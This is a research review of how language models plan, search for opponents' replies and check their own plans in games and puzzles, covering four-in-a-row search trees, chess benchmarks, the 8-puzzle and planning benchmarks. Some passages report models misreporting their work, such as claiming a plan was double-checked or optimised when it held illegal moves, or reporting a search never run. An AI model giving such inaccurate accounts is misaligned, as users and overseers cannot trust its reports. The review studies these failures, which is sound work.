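In a one-player puzzle such as Sokoban, only the player's own moves can lead to a dead end, but in a two-player game an opponent is trying to make the plan fail. To find a reply that refutes its plan, a model has to search for the opponent's best moves as well as its own.

Game programs do this with the minimax rule. If s is a position and s′ stands for any position one move later, the value of s is

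V(s) = the highest V(s′) if the planner is to move, or the lowest V(s′) if the opponent is to move.

A model that leaves out the opponent's best reply will therefore overrate its plan.

### A threat that loses

In the version of four-in-a-row used here, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, the pieces do not drop to the bottom. In this position, White (○) is to move against Black (●):

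| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | ○ | | | | | |
| 2 | | | | ○ | | | | | |
| 3 | | | | | ● | ● | | | |
| 4 | | | | | | | | | |

Playing d4 loses for White, though it is tempting because it gives White three pieces in column d and a threat to win at d3. Black has to block at d3, which gives Black three in a row on d3, e3 and f3, with both ends open. Black can then win at either c3 or g3, and White can block only one of them.

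White should play d3 instead. This also makes three in the column and closes one end of Black's row. Black has to block at d4, which leaves Black with no line of three, and White moves again.

After White plays d4, there are 31 empty squares, but White's threat means that only one reply needs checking. A model that considers Black's turn at all can therefore find the refutation easily. But a correct choice doesn't prove that the model looked ahead. A model that judges only the board after its own move might also choose correctly, because d3 gets in the way of Black's pair and d4 doesn't.

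### Search trees from reasoning traces

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose this game partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess. They ran a 1,404-game tournament in which each of 27 models played every other model four times. They then analysed 9,696 traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read.

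GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. Each first move the model considered starts a branch, with the opponent's replies one level down, the model's answers below those, and so on. The breadth of a tree is the number of first moves, and its depth is the number of moves in the longest line. For example, if the model considered d4 followed by Black's block at d3, and separately considered d3 as a first move, the tree would have a breadth of two and a depth of two.

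The conversion had to leave out squares that a trace mentioned only to describe the board. A simple text search could not make this distinction and found 18.1 squares per trace, while a person found 6.3 that the model was considering as moves. A person also converted 140 traces by hand, and GPT-5 produced exactly the same tree for 75% of them and a tree of the same depth for 98.6%.

Those 140 hand-made trees contain 800 candidate first moves but only 186 immediate replies by the opponent, so more than three quarters of the candidates have no reply. The models paid more attention to the opponent than these counts suggest, because they often scanned the board for threats before discussing any candidate, and the trees omit those scans.

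The average depth of a model's trees ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, with a mean of 1.78 across the models. Earlier research estimated a depth of four to six moves for human players of this game, though it inferred this from the moves they chose. A tree with a depth of one contains only the model's own moves, so it cannot include an opponent's reply that defeats the plan.

Models with larger trees tended to win more games. When Chen and colleagues used breadth and depth together to predict win rates, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). This is weak evidence against the value of looking ahead, because it comes from only 14 models, most of which rarely looked far. It also concerns each model's overall win rate, not the quality of individual moves.

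### Why the planning looks myopic

A model might write out a long line of play and then ignore it. To test this, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move from the tree. They scored positions with a formula, h(s), that rewards central pieces and unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts the opponent's. They then calculated the value of each candidate as

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (the highest or lowest V(s′), depending on who is to move).

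Setting γ = 1 applies the minimax rule to the whole tree, while γ = 0 counts only the board right after the candidate move. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model with enough data. On turns where the two settings disagreed, γ = 0 predicted the actual move 1,236 times and γ = 1 predicted it 512 times. Chen and colleagues call the planning myopic because the models wrote out deeper lines but chose moves as if they had not.

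Part of this gap may come from the trees being incomplete. The full-tree version scores an examined candidate after the opponent's reply and an unexamined one after the model's own move, when the board usually looks better for the model. It may therefore give a move a lower score just because the model examined it. The formula weights the player about to move differently, which could correct some of this but probably not all.

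In a second experiment that avoids the problem, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the reasoning traces of three models and had each model choose again. Deleting the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. When they put back only the paragraphs about the candidate move itself, the choice changed on 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Putting back the deeper lines as well lowered this only to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

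The experiment included a comparison for rejected moves, where refutations should matter most. Deleting only the deeper lines from the longest discussion of a rejected move changed the model's choice on at most 2.1% of turns. If the models had often rejected tempting moves because of replies in those lines, deleting the replies should have led them to choose more of those moves. However, some discussions may not have contained a refutation, and a short refutation in the same paragraph as the candidate move could have escaped deletion. A sharper test would use only rejected moves that actually lose to a reply in the trace, and delete only that reply.

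The models that won more also gave more weight to the opponent's threats relative to their own. In the example above, that weighting would be enough for a model to prefer d3 to d4 without considering any reply. A model can therefore avoid some refutations by evaluating the current position well, and its trace may then contain no rejected plan for a researcher to count.

### Chess with thinking on and off

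In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) asked models 3,500 chess questions, ranging from listing legal moves to solving short tactical puzzles and judging who was ahead. They ran six of the models with thinking on and off, and thinking raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points. GPT-5 improved from 44.0% to 79.3%, and its average output rose from about 1,200 to 9,100 tokens per question. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 41.7% to 51.8%.

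The runs with thinking also had a higher token limit, 32,000 instead of 8,192, but GPT-5 without thinking used far fewer tokens on average than either limit. The overall score is a bigger problem here because it includes many questions that don't involve an opponent's replies. The tactical puzzles do, and they were the hardest category, with an average accuracy of 17.4% across all runs. But the benchmark scores only the first move of each solution, so a model can get a puzzle right without finding the opponent's best defence.

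Wen and colleagues also found that when GPT-5 made mistakes with thinking on, it had sometimes misread the board and sometimes analysed the position soundly but then given the wrong move. Adding a list of the pieces to the prompt improved the models' results considerably. Models may therefore miss some refutations because they misread where a piece is, and a longer search from the same wrong position would not fix that.

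### Failing to answer a check

A chess player whose king is under attack is in check and must end the attack on the next move. Any other move is illegal because the opponent could reply by capturing the king. Failing to answer a check is therefore one of the simplest ways to overlook a reply that defeats a plan.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, report that models often made this mistake. They had eleven models play chess, with 40 games for each pair. The models received the position and the earlier moves, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the only feedback was that the move was invalid. A model had three retries and lost the game if they all failed.

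The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and GPT-5.2 usually needed fewer than one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game, probably in part because the models had memorised common openings.

These retry counts include only errors that a model failed to catch before submitting its move, including formatting errors. They leave out errors it caught while reasoning and legal moves that lost a piece, since neither led to a retry. Because the model is told that its move was invalid, a successful retry is evidence that it can repair an error, but not that it can recognise one unaided.

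### Playing a move after refuting it

A model can also find the refutation of a move and still play that move. *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) had a stronger and a weaker model solve the same chess puzzles. Another language model then compared their traces and wrote advice for the weaker one. The advice for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B includes a warning not to commit to a move that its own analysis has already shown to be bad.

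The paper does not report how often this happened, and the model that wrote the advice did not know the correct solutions. Qwen solved 39.0% of the puzzles with the advice and 24.8% without it, but the advice contained many other rules that could explain the improvement. Still, the warning is consistent with the errors in *ChessQA* and with the finding that deeper lines had little influence on moves in four-in-a-row.

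A model may find the refutation of a move in its reasoning trace and still play the move. A researcher who scores only the move will conclude that the model missed the refutation, while one who scores only the trace will count the attempt as a success. Scoring the move and the trace separately would show whether longer reasoning helps models find refutations, act on them, or both.

### Revising after a defeat

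Losing a game reveals that a model's plan was flawed, but the model still has to decide whether to change it. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with AdvGameBench, a benchmark made up of a tower-defence game, a card battle and a duel between teams of characters. Each model submits a complete plan, such as which units to buy and where to place them, instead of responding to its opponent move by move. A simulator plays the two plans against each other, and a model can then revise its plan for the next round.

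The study covered 12 models and 4,320 rounds. Its "over-correction risk rate" is the share of failures (losses or rule violations) after which a model changed its plan. The name is misleading, because the rate doesn't include cases where a model spoiled a plan that worked. The correction success rate is the share of these changes that turned a loss into a win or removed a rule violation.

Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the share of failures each model repaired. The last column shows this estimate for six of the models.

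| Model | Games won | Changed plan after failure | Changes that succeeded | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 24.5% | 78.6% | 19% |
| o3 | 74.2% | 40.0% | 73.7% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% | 48.4% | 63.3% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.5% | 77.7% | 61.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 79.4% | 56.8% | 45% |
| Qwen-Plus | 25.6% | 81.6% | 24.3% | 20% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the precision of revisions matters more than their frequency, and that revising often may be counterproductive. They report a correlation of −0.51 between how often models revised and how often the revisions worked, though other parts of the paper give −0.40 and −0.34. None of the three correlations is statistically significant. The −0.51 also depends almost entirely on o3 and o3-mini. The averages listed for the other ten models give a correlation of about −0.04.

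The last column of the table is another reason to doubt the conclusion. o3-mini's changes usually worked, but it made so few that it repaired about the same share of its failures as Qwen-Plus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its plans much more often and repaired nearly half of its failures. (The paper's text puts o3-mini's rate of changing plans at 49.3%, which would mean it repaired about 39%, but its rates in the individual games fit the lower figure.) These numbers are not good evidence that frequent revision does harm, though they don't prove that it is better either, because the strongest models' few defeats may have been harder to fix.

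Many of the failures also had little to do with the opponent. A plan that went over budget lost automatically, and the correlation between going over budget and winning was −0.95. Qwen-Plus overspent in about half of its turns. It could have caught those errors by adding up the costs.

### Prompts that help in one run and hurt in the next

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompts can make models play games better. With reflection, the model commented on its earlier moves after every turn. With heuristic revision, it also rewrote a list of rules of thumb after each game and kept the new version only if its score improved. With planning, it simulated up to three steps ahead before choosing a move.

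One of the games was Rock Paper Scissors against an opponent that favoured certain moves. The table shows scores from three runs per prompt. The human score was 43.

| Model | Prompt | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 16.0 | 17.15 | 17.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Reflection and heuristic revision | 12 | 26 | 36 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Plain | 16.4 | 16.5 | 19.05 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Reflection and planning | 10 | 11 | 33 |
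| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 21.55 | 22.2 | 25.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reflection and planning | 27 | 30 | 37 |

Planning nearly doubled Mistral's score in one run and cut it by more than a third in another, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. Only the largest model did better with planning in all three runs. The scores for the longer prompts in this table are all whole numbers, unlike those for the plain prompt. They may only be rounded, but if the longer prompts were tested on fewer games, chance would explain some of the variation between runs.

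In another game, the model had to deliver a message while avoiding an enemy. Reflection and planning lowered the median score of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.10 to −1.00, although its best score rose to 1.00. Wong and colleagues found that the model became so cautious about the enemy that it took detours and ran out of steps. Looking for refutations can therefore produce false alarms, where a model gives up a good plan because of a danger it could have ignored.

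### Lunt's 90 games

Lunt (2025), in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, describes a small tournament as a pilot experiment. The six players were a program that played random legal moves, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a team of five people who took turns. Each pair of players met once in chess, Go on a small board, Connect 4 and a newly invented variant of each. The models received a list of legal moves and a request to think deeply. A win earned one point and a draw half a point, so a player could score at most 10 points across a game and its variant.

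| Player | Chess and variant | Go and variant | Connect 4 and variant | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| People | 9.5 | 9 | 5 | 23.5 |

Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, which applies known rules of thumb and calculates a few moves ahead, from deep thinking, which discovers new patterns in a game too large to calculate. He argues that language models have improved mainly at shallow thinking. As evidence, he cites two results: the human players beat GPT-5 at the most complex games but not at the simplest, and the models' ratings were closer together in the complex games than in the simple ones.

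GPT-5 played the people only once in each game, so the first comparison covers only six games. In the Connect 4 variant, the people scored one point out of five and the random player scored two, which shows how unreliable such small samples are. On the second argument, Lunt notes that ratings from different groups of games are not comparable. He also says that the experiment proves nothing definitively.

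The design cannot show whether GPT-5's success came from longer reasoning, better training or both, because each model differs from the previous one in training and general ability. The effort settings also differed, with GPT-5 at medium and GPT-4.1 nominally at high, although GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model.

### One model at two effort levels

The four-in-a-row tournament included a controlled test of effort, because Chen and colleagues entered GPT-OSS-120B at both medium and high effort. At high effort, it produced larger search trees and won more games. Since the weights were identical, the extra reasoning is the most likely cause of the improvement.

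Each version played 104 games, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test also doesn't show that the larger trees caused the extra wins, or that the model found more refutations. The model may just have evaluated more first moves and found a better one.

Poker would be a harder test because the opponent's cards are hidden, so a model has to consider replies from many possible hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 900,000 hands between ten models, but used each model's default settings, so the results don't show how reasoning effort affects play. Skill in one game may not carry over to another. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest chess rating but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most.

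Chen and colleagues published their four-in-a-row game logs, which contain the data needed for further analysis. A program that searches for forced wins could identify which candidate moves in GPT-OSS-120B's traces lose to a particular reply. Researchers could then count, at each effort level, how often the model wrote down that reply and how often it then chose a different move.

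## Comparing model generations

Newer language models solve far more planning tasks than older ones, but a new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. Its developers may have changed its pretraining data, given it more training in reasoning, allowed it longer reasoning traces and connected it to tools. Any of these changes can raise its success rate without making it better at noticing flaws in its own plans. In the earlier notation, a new generation may have a higher p (more first plans that work), a higher d (more flaws detected) or a higher r (more detected flaws repaired). Most comparisons report only the final score, including the comparison of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on board games.

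### From o1-preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The first big jump in planning scores came in 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld tasks, compared with 62.6% for the best non-reasoning model, Llama 3.1 405B. In Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the words, o1-preview solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%. When the names were random strings, it solved 37.3%.

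Those tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. On 110 larger tasks, whose shortest plans take 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. The number of reasoning tokens it used levelled off on longer tasks, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that the early version had a built-in limit. It is therefore unclear whether o1-preview missed flaws in its longer plans or had too few reasoning tokens to check for them.

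Corrêa and colleagues set much harder tasks, some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models attempted each of the 360 tasks once, without tools, while classical planning programs had 30 minutes per task.

| Solver | Tasks solved | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
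| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the planner Scorpion Maidu could be due to chance. Gemini did better in a domain about collecting spanners, where it solved all 45 tasks and the planner solved 30, but worse in Sokoban, where it solved 15 of 45 and the planner solved 22. The planner typically needs only seconds on one processor core. Still, a general language model matched specialised programs on tasks where GPT-3.5 had scored zero.

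Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to training for reasoning, which is likely because GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already a reasoning model, so something else must have improved too. Every model ran at its default settings, so longer reasoning traces could account for part of the gain.

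The Gemini traces suggest one way to succeed without detecting any flaws. On blocks tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This wastes moves, but it avoids mistakes like picking up A too early in the five-step plan. Learning such a method raises a model's p, and therefore its score, even if d stays the same.

### The 8-puzzle

Schepanowski and Ling (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*. They used the 8-puzzle, a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one blank. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. Every solvable position needs at most 31 moves, and every move can be undone, so there are no dead ends.

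Four models attempted the same 50 random puzzles without tools, with limits of 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes per response. The plain prompt contained only the rules and the answer format. The chain-of-thought prompt added three worked examples that redrew the board after each move. The algorithm-of-thought prompt showed the same three boards being solved with a simple search guided by how far the tiles were from their places. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the plain prompt, 22% with chain-of-thought and 30% with algorithm-of-thought.

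| Model | Best result in one attempt | Best result with extra attempts | With a list of legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Illegal moves were the main cause of failure for Gemini and Llama. GPT-5-mini did worse with the longer prompts, partly because it more often declined to answer or asked for clarification. Schepanowski and Ling reasonably count both responses as failures, but a model that declines may have noticed that it has no working plan.

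A flaw in a plan can be as small as one missing move. In one published example, the model lists 18 moves, and the eighth is illegal because it slides tile 1 diagonally from the top right corner into the centre. When told about the illegal move and restarted from that board, the model gives a plan that works, which is the rest of the old plan with one move added at the front to slide tile 6 into the centre.

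In that example, the researchers' program found the flaw for the model. After every failed attempt, it restarted the puzzle from the last valid board and allowed up to three more attempts. The prompt either presented the board as a new puzzle, described the previous failure, or described the failure and gave the length of the shortest solution. With the fullest feedback and the search examples, GPT-5-Thinking reached 68%. The program located the error even in the version without feedback, so these gains are evidence of repair or fresh attempts, not of detection. The puzzles GPT-5-Thinking solved took about 75,000 tokens and 49 moves on average, when 21 moves would have been enough.

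In the last experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, for up to 50 moves. None solved any puzzles. Every GPT-5-Thinking attempt ended because the model returned to an earlier board, while GPT-5-mini usually moved aimlessly until it reached the limit. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal.

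I think the set-up explains much of this result. The program called the model separately for every move and showed it only the current board, the legal moves and its previous move, so the model could not carry a plan from one call to the next. It could tell when a move would undo its last one, but any other loop in the 8-puzzle takes at least 12 moves, and to avoid one the model would have had to remember boards it no longer saw. Only the immediate reversals are clearly a failure to use information the model had.

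### Why the same models can do well and badly

Both studies tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can't explain the difference. GPT-5 solved 57% of the planning tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues but at most 30% of the 8-puzzles in one attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 45% of the planning tasks and one of the 50 8-puzzles.

A long plan can be easier to write than a short one, because many of the planning tasks have a method that a model can repeat hundreds of times, such as clearing the towers and rebuilding them. The 8-puzzle requires search, because moving one tile into place often displaces another. Sokoban also requires search, and its results are closer to those on the 8-puzzle, with GPT-5 solving 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24%.

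The answer format may matter as well. An 8-puzzle answer lists only tile numbers, not their positions, and leaving out one number invalidates the moves that follow. An action such as "stack A on B" at least names the objects involved. The prompts also differed, since Corrêa and colleagues gave every model a checklist of common pitfalls.

The 8-puzzle scoring was also stricter. An attempt ended when a board position repeated, although the plain prompt allowed any valid solution. A roundabout plan that would have reached the goal could therefore count as a failure.

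Schepanowski and Ling warn that the models often present flawed solutions as if they were correct, which is a problem for users. However, the plain prompt told the models to output only the final list of moves, which left little room to express doubt. The study also did not examine the reasoning behind the answers, so a model might have checked its plan badly or not at all.

### A "double-checked" plan with an illegal move

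In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala (2025) gave several models a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares, and asked for the shortest solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its trace that it had double-checked the plan several times, but its seventh move slid the Snake piece left into a square that the Flower piece already occupied.

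When Sotala asked about move seven, Claude identified an error in its description of Snake's position, but its corrected version still contained the illegal slide. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally at some point. They recognised the illegal move once Sotala pointed it out, so they could apply the rule but hadn't done so while checking.

The shortest solution has 15 moves. Each legal move takes one piece one square closer to its target or one square further from it. At the start, the six pieces' distances to their targets add up to 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15, so no solution can have fewer than 15 moves. Because each move changes this total by one, every valid solution must also have an odd number of moves. GPT-4.5's output included a 30-move solution and the claim that it was "carefully reasoned and optimized", but no legal plan of 30 moves can solve this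 puzzle.

Readers tried other models on the same puzzle. According to their comments, o1 and o3 solved it by writing and running a search program, and o4-mini-high, which gave a valid 15-move plan, probably did the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search method, then reported a 23-move answer from a search it had not run. These are single attempts, and the successes are weak evidence of whether models can check a plan by reading it, because the program did the checking.

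Sotala was originally 70% confident that reasoning models would not fix such failures. After discussing it with readers, he lowered this to 30% at most, partly because a model could learn to check whether its answer contradicts what it established earlier. No one seems to have systematically retested the puzzle on late-2026 models without tools.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as plan verifiers

Comparing how well two model generations detect flaws is fairer when both check the same plans. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same plans from PlanBench, so neither model was checking its own work. The models only had to classify each plan as valid or invalid, without identifying the flaw.

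In the direct test, the model read the plan and gave a verdict. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, even though GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort. The published precision and recall make it possible to calculate how often each model made each kind of error:

| Verifier | Sound plans rejected | Flawed plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Most of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o therefore came from no longer rejecting sound plans. GPT-4o already caught about 97% of the flawed ones, partly because it rejected so many plans. By the measure used earlier for critics, approval from GPT-4o multiplied the odds that a plan was sound by about 23, and approval from GPT-5 multiplied them by about 200.

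In the other test, the model translated the plan into a formal description of states and transitions, plus a formula for the goal. A separate program, NuSMV, then checked whether the plan satisfied the formula. GPT-4o was right 52.1% of the time and GPT-5 95.9%, excluding translations that NuSMV could not use (35% of GPT-4o's and 7% of GPT-5's). Counting those as failures lowers the scores to about 34% and 89%.

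Both models did worse with a formal checker, NuSMV, than without one. NuSMV checks only the description it receives, so its result can be correct for a description that misstates the plan. Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's description passed but did not fully match the original plan.

GPT-5's direct score is nearly perfect, so this test is now too easy to be useful for comparing frontier models. The score also suggests that a recent model needs little reasoning to check someone else's short plan against written rules.

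### Detection and repair in 2026

The most informative comparison of model generations so far is of terminal agents, which are models that do computer tasks by typing commands. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten models three times on 89 tasks. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. A program then replayed the commands up to that point and ran the official test, which showed whether the solution was already correct before the agent began checking it.

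The table includes two pairs of models from successive Qwen generations with the same parameter counts.

| Model | First solution right | Errors exposed by the agent's checks | Exposed errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 31% | 45% |
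| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |

In both pairs, the newer model wrote better first solutions and repaired more of the errors it exposed, but it did not expose a larger share of its errors. Someone who saw only the final scores might credit the newer models with better error detection. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3.6-27B never reached a complete solution in 15% of its runs, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor. Those runs are missing from the first three columns, and if they were mostly on harder tasks, the newer model's figures overstate its performance.

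Across all ten models, the correlation between final accuracy and the share of errors exposed is about −0.92, based on the averages listed for each model. The errors left in better models' first solutions are probably subtler, as with larger reasoning budgets, and these models may also have caught more errors before reaching a complete solution. The correlation therefore does not show that better models are worse at checking.

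"Exposed" is also broader than "noticed". Luo and colleagues counted an error as detected if the output of a check clearly contradicted the task, even if the agent initially overlooked it. The measure therefore depends heavily on whether the agent ran the right check. An agent that only reads a plan gets no such output.

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6-Sol could write general plans, which solve every valid task in a domain instead of just one. It succeeded in all 13 domains tested. The proof checker Lean accepted the general plans, and VAL accepted the plans they produced for six small tasks per domain. Because GPT-5.6-Sol had up to four rounds of debugging, this result shows what a 2026 model can do with outside checks but doesn't measure how many flaws it would have found alone.

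Results without a validator's help are more mixed. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), four models planned in five domains. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan at once. When the models acted step by step and one illegal action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. Acting step by step is in principle no harder, because an agent can read the task, write the whole plan and then carry it out. But the agents mostly acted without looking at the current state, and illegal actions ended most of the failed attempts. Adding a critic or a memory of past reflections did not help.

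The models also recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts, below o1-preview's 27% on contradictory blocks goals. The lower figure doesn't mean that detection has got worse since 2024, because the tasks were different and at least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and already old. Success varied more between models than between prompts, so the choice of models matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of LongPuzzleBench's 16 objectives, which better indicates how well a late-2026 model can plan but doesn't measure detection.

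### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Reasoning effort can affect results more than model generation does. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on planning trips and shopping within budgets and other constraints. At high effort, GPT-5 got 31.6% of the plans entirely right and GPT-5.2 got 44.6%, but GPT-5.2 got only 4.5% with reasoning turned off. A comparison that doesn't control for reasoning effort could therefore make the newer model look far better or far worse than the older one.

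Tool use needs the same control. GPT-5.2 at high effort made about 224 tool calls per travel task, so it may have done well partly because it looked up more facts. Claude Opus 4.5 is a clearer case, because turning on thinking raised its share of correct travel plans from 6.7% to 22.7% while its tool calls fell slightly. On shopping, thinking made almost no difference (45.8% without it and 45.0% with it). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 140 of Opus's failed attempts with thinking on and found that the most common problems were in how parts of a plan fitted together, such as activities that overlapped in time. A final check of the itinerary could have caught many of these problems.

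To compare detection across two generations, researchers could extend the saved-plan test described earlier by having each model review both models' plans, with the same prompt, the same number of reasoning tokens and no tools. If the newer model finds more flaws in the same plans, without rejecting more of the sound ones, it is a better reviewer. If both models find fewer flaws in the newer model's plans, those flaws are subtler.

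The same design would show whether a model is especially lenient towards its own errors. *Verification Mirage* tested this by having six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to medical image questions, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for judges that were lenient overall and for errors that were hard for all the models to spot, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' flawed plans would accept 37% to 68% of its own. A newer model that is good at finding flaws in an older model's plans may therefore miss many in its own.

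Even this design would not show which change in training made the newer model better. To find that out, researchers need to start from one base model and vary only the later training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) does this with small models, comparing training to solve problems with training to judge solutions. The models trained to judge solutions became much more accurate at verifying their own and needed significantly fewer tokens to solve a problem. If larger models behave the same way, a new generation could be better at noticing its flaws with shorter traces.
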